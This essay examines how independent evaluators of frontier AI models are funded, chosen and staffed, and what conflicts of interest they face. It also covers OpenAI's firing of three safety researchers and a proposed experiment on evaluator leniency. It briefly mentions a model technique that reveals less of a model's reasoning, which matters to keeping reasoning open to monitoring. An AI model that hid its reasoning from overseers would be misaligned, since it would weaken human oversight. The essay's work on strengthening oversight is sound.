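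Transluce and its staff take no payment for their pilot at OpenAI, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and workspace. That support seems harmless, since an evaluator could not realistically provide its own copy of OpenAI's systems. Transluce's planned return in early 2027 is a greater risk to its independence, because it may be negotiating the terms with OpenAI while it finishes its report on the company.

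Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. When Anthropic announced the agreement, it said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

Accenture is large enough to survive losing a contract, so it depends less on the fee than a small nonprofit would. Its other business with Anthropic is a bigger concern. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A finding that Claude is unsafe could therefore damage services Accenture sells and tools its own staff use.

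In October 2026, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture seems unlikely to meet that standard because of its commercial ties. Separating its evaluation team from its sales team would help, but both would still answer to the same executives.

Another possible conflict of interest arises when a developer might buy its evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four outside groups, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an evaluator that might later accept such an offer has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with the company it examines.

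### Small teams and large companies

Current budgets for the main evaluators are hard to find, but some team sizes are public. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo Research is sending six to OpenAI for four months. For comparison, Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, guessed that the 1,386 signers of a petition to slow AI development made up 8% to 10% of all staff at the leading developers, which implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

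Checkers also have far less money than developers. AVERI, a nonprofit that develops auditing standards, had raised $7.5 million by January 2026. Koivula and Tlaie put the annual capital spending of top AI companies at $19 billion to $100 billion in 2025, so even the lowest spender among them spent $7.5 million about every three and a half hours.

A small team can be honest and still depend on the developer, because it has no time to investigate for itself and has to accept the company's summaries. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He contrasted METR's team with the resident examiners at large banks, who work in teams, rotate their staff and draw on decades of experience. His criticism is fair if the goal is to examine the whole company, but six people can still examine a narrow claim well if they choose it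 themselves.

### Pooled, levied and public funding

Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year for a top company. Assuming an evaluator costs $500,000 a year in salary and overheads, a top company's contribution would pay for 20 to 100 evaluators.

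If Anthropic spreads its spending under the Accenture agreement evenly, it would spend at least $200 million a year, four times the top of that range. Developers can evidently afford the fund, but they would have to give up control of the money. Capital spending may also be the wrong basis for the charge, because a developer that rents its computing power could spend billions on AI and own few data centres. A charge based on total computing spending would be harder to avoid.

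An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. A separate institute at first managed a smaller AI safety fund for the Frontier Model Forum, which provides some precedent. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Forum bring together the founding members and provide the first money. That would start the fund quickly, but it could also let an industry body influence who sits on the board and what counts as a qualified evaluator.

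If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes a report can stop paying. A legal levy removes this threat, although someone still has to keep the industry from gaining control of the fund. Governments could pay from general taxation instead, which would protect evaluators from developers but expose them to political pressure. A government that wants its country to lead in AI may not welcome bad news about its biggest company, and a later government may cut the budget.

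How an evaluator is assigned matters at least as much as who pays for the evaluation. Suppose one of five qualified evaluators is lenient. A developer that chooses its own evaluator can pick the lenient one every time, but a random draw selects it only one time in five. Under random assignment, an evaluator also gains no customers by being lenient, so it has less reason to stay that way.

The draw would have to be limited to people with the right skills, so that a biologist does not end up assessing network security. Developers could reject an evaluator over a specific security risk or conflict of interest, and the fund would decide whether the objection is sound. If developers could reject anyone without giving a reason, they would effectively be choosing their own evaluators again.

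### Dependence without payment

Evaluators depend on developers for access. METR lists 22 published risk assessments and capability evaluations, 19 of them done in partnership with a developer. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR could test those without the companies' help because the models' weights are public. METR would have much less to study if the American companies stopped inviting it, and both sides know this when they negotiate. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, experts worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

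People also move between developers and the organisations that evaluate them. An evaluator who used to work for a developer may still own shares in it, because employees often cannot sell for some years, and an evaluator who hopes to work for one may avoid offending it. Koivula and Tlaie warn about both. But a ban on hiring former employees would exclude many of the people who know where to look for problems. Evaluation organisations could require staff to sell their shares, or keep staff who cannot yet sell from assessing that developer. They could also make staff wait a year or two before joining a company they have assessed, though the wait would have to be paid to be fair.

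Evaluators and developers' safety staff also read the same papers and often write them together. In 2025, for example, outside researchers and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta jointly argued for monitoring models' written reasoning. If they were all wrong about how much that reasoning reveals, they would be unlikely to notice. A shared outlook can also make evaluators too harsh, if the people most drawn to the work already expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Adding evaluators from other fields is a sensible response to both problems, although they would need time to learn the subject.

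Bazerman and colleagues, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat result is encouraging because auditors became more truthful when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, while embedded evaluators may spend months sharing an office with the people they assess.

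### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

The dismissals followed a press report on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research and had worked on the Hugging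 Face investigation.

OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a statement by the company's research leaders that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It had not approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but said this was not the only reason for the firings. It has not publicly described the breaches in detail.

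All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, and that he had removed company secrets before sharing it.

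Wang said OpenAI fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed access to it for her work and had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier. She said she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to reporters.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish for legal reasons, or its stated reasons may be a pretext. A company has to be able to protect its secrets, and talking to an evaluator should not make an employee impossible to fire. But employees have the same limited information as everyone else, and they now know that informal contact with an outside researcher can figure in a dismissal. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties. He has an interest in the dispute, but their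 fear would be reasonable whether his account or OpenAI's is correct.

The three also sent OpenAI's leadership a letter, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. They ask the company to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, and keep its promise to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. Clear rules on working with outside groups would protect the company's secrets as well as its staff. Anthropic has partly set such rules by telling employees to share information with METR except in listed categories.

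The three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR. It has not done so, and in November it announced agreements with groups including METR. METR has since hired Greenblatt, but it declined to comment on the dismissals, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR may not know the facts, but if it was also discussing its next assessment with OpenAI, it would have had another reason to stay quiet.

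Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November, but OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly.

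### The evidence for each safeguard

The Gujarat package has the strongest evidence, a randomised experiment with hundreds of plants, but all of that evidence comes from pollution audits. Applying it to AI is an analogy, though a better one than Enron, because the experiment measured what happened when the incentives changed. The experiment is not evidence for adopting central payment alone while developers keep choosing their evaluators.

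The evidence for rotation and licensing is weaker. Gujarat had both, and its auditors still missed or hid most violations. The case for bans on owning shares, waiting periods before changing jobs, and protected ways for staff to speak to evaluators rests on common sense and practice in other professions. All three are easy enough to be worth adopting anyway. Protection for staff is especially worthwhile because evaluators may not learn about a problem if staff are afraid to mention it.

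Researchers could directly test how incentives affect AI evaluators. They would give several teams the same company records and models, with planted faults. They would tell half of the teams that the developer will choose who gets the next contract, and the other half that a fund will choose by lot. If the developer's choice raised the share of faults that teams failed to report from 20% to 40%, researchers would need about 80 faults in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if each team examined several faults, because a lenient team would probably be lenient about all of them.
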